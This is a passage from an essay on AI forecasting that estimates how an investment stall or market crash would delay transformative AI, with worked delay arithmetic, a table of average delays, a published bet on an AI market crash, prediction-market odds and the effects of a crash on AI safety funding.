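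In a late stall, a developer could lose the chips it already uses, a danger the equations leave out. A software-only loop needs no new chips, but the developer has to keep the ones it has, and developers such as Anthropic rent most of theirs. If a developer can't pay its bills, the chips go to somebody else and the loop stops, however good its algorithms are. A richer company might buy the chips and continue the loop, but it would also need the models and the people.

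It seems reasonable to count the full delay for a stall that starts in the next year or two, since Cunningham and colleagues' numbers suggest that AI's help with research is still too small to sustain an acceleration by itself. For a stall that begins once AI does most of the research, the estimate should range from almost nothing to the full delay, because nobody has shown how much progress AI can make in research without more computing power.

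### Adding a stall to a forecast

Forecasters can use simple arithmetic to account for a possible stall in their date for transformative AI. Suppose AI would arrive in four years with uninterrupted funding, the chance of a stall is 15% each year, and at most one stall can occur, delaying AI by two years. The chance of four years without a stall is 0.85⁴, or 52%. That leaves a 48% chance of a two-year delay, so the average delay is about one year.

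The median doesn't change, because AI still arrives on time in 52% of cases. A forecaster who publishes only a median could add this stall to the forecast and still report the same date.

| Yearly chance of a stall | AI 2 years away | AI 4 years away | AI 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 years | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 15% | 0.6 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 30% | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |

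The table shows the average delay. The yearly chance of a stall is a guess based on little evidence. Todd once estimated from option prices that Nvidia's shares had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year. Share prices can halve without a stall following, so 15% may be too high for an ordinary year, but perhaps not for one that begins with chip shares 40% below their peak.

Long stalls are rare but raise the average delay a lot. Suppose one stall in ten delays transformative AI by ten years, roughly the earlier estimate for a repeat of the railway stall after 1847. If AI would arrive in four years without a stall, the average delay rises from 1.0 to 1.3 years. AI still arrives within six years in 95% of cases, but it takes fourteen in the other 5%. That 5% accounts for more than a third of the average delay.

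The effect is easier to see in real forecasts, which cover a range of dates. If AI is equally likely to be two, four, six or eight years away, the chance that it arrives within four years is 50%. Adding the 15% risk of a two-year stall lowers that chance to 38%.

Investors are more likely to give up if progress disappoints, so the chance of a stall depends partly on how hard AI is to build, which the analysis so far has ignored. Suppose the yearly chance of a stall is 5% if AI is four years away and 20% if it is twelve years away. The average delay is then about five months in the first case and nearly two years in the second, so stalls mostly delay AI when it was going to be late anyway. A forecast that leaves out stalls will therefore tend to be most wrong about its latest dates.

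Leaving out stalls is tolerable in best-case forecasts, in rough estimates of how long takeoff lasts, and when transformative AI is only a year or two away, since the average delay is then half a year, less than most forecasters' own uncertainty. Omitting them is a mistake in a forecast that gives the probability of AI by a certain year, and a serious mistake in one that estimates the chance that AI is still more than ten years away.

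### Published odds

Few people have published a probability for an investment stall, and most of the available numbers are about something else. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025) describes the best-known bet, between two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus. Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000 if the AI market doesn't crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000 if it does. These odds favour Remmelt if the chance of a crash is above 16.7%.

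For their bet, Remmelt and Marcus defined a crash as at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business missing set revenue targets. Remmelt initially gave himself about a 25% chance of winning because he thought AI companies were spending too much on data centres to sell products that were becoming commodities. He later lowered this to 12.5% because so many paying customers seemed unlikely to leave. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, mostly from accidents such as fraud or turmoil at one of the companies.

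By a commenter's calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic had both earned more by early 2026 than their targets for the whole year. Marcus asked for his money and offered to make a similar bet again. The sell-off in AI shares started that October, too late to help Remmelt, and it wouldn't have counted even if it had come earlier.

The bet was a fair test of whether customers would keep paying, but it couldn't detect an investment stall. Remmelt thought a crash by 2029 was likely, and that it would most plausibly hit investment while subscription revenue mostly held up. Marcus could therefore have been right about revenue by 2026 and Remmelt about investment by 2029.

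A play-money prediction market, *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030*, stood at 65% in April 2026. It resolves on whether economists generally agree that markets significantly overvalued AI companies. The 65% is not the probability of a stall, because companies could keep building data centres at full speed despite such agreement, or stall without it. One trader put the odds of a general AI bubble at 15% or less but didn't want to tie up funds for five years, which is a good reason to give the 65% little weight.

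*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* defines a bubble in a way that is closer to what matters for spending. It calls generative AI a bubble if companies can't earn enough from it to justify what they invest, and adds that AI might still transform the economy. The author doesn't give a probability for this, but in the comments gives maybe 20% to a scenario in which developers keep scaling up until around 2030 and their models keep getting better as a result. That estimate came before AI revenue grew so quickly in 2026.

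None of these numbers can directly replace the 15% in the calculation, because each refers to a different event. A useful question would be whether the largest cloud companies' combined capital expenditure will fall from one calendar year to the next, and whether they will blame weak demand.

### What a crash would do to AI safety work

People who work on AI safety would gain time from a crash but probably lose money and influence. Todd expects funding to tighten because many donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares, and their other investments would probably drop at the same time. He also thinks the public might dismiss people who had warned about AI as alarmists, which would make new laws harder to pass for some years. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* similarly predicts that funders and journalists would lose interest, and recommends that safety researchers work more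 closely with people who study the harm AI already does. Remmelt saw an opportunity in a crash and planned to spend his winnings on organising communities against the weakened AI companies. The extra time may also come before it is most useful. Davidson thinks safety research is especially useful when researchers can study systems that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and these would exist mainly during takeoff. If a stall delays the start of takeoff by a year or two but makes takeoff shorter, researchers get more time with weaker systems and less with the ones they most need to study.
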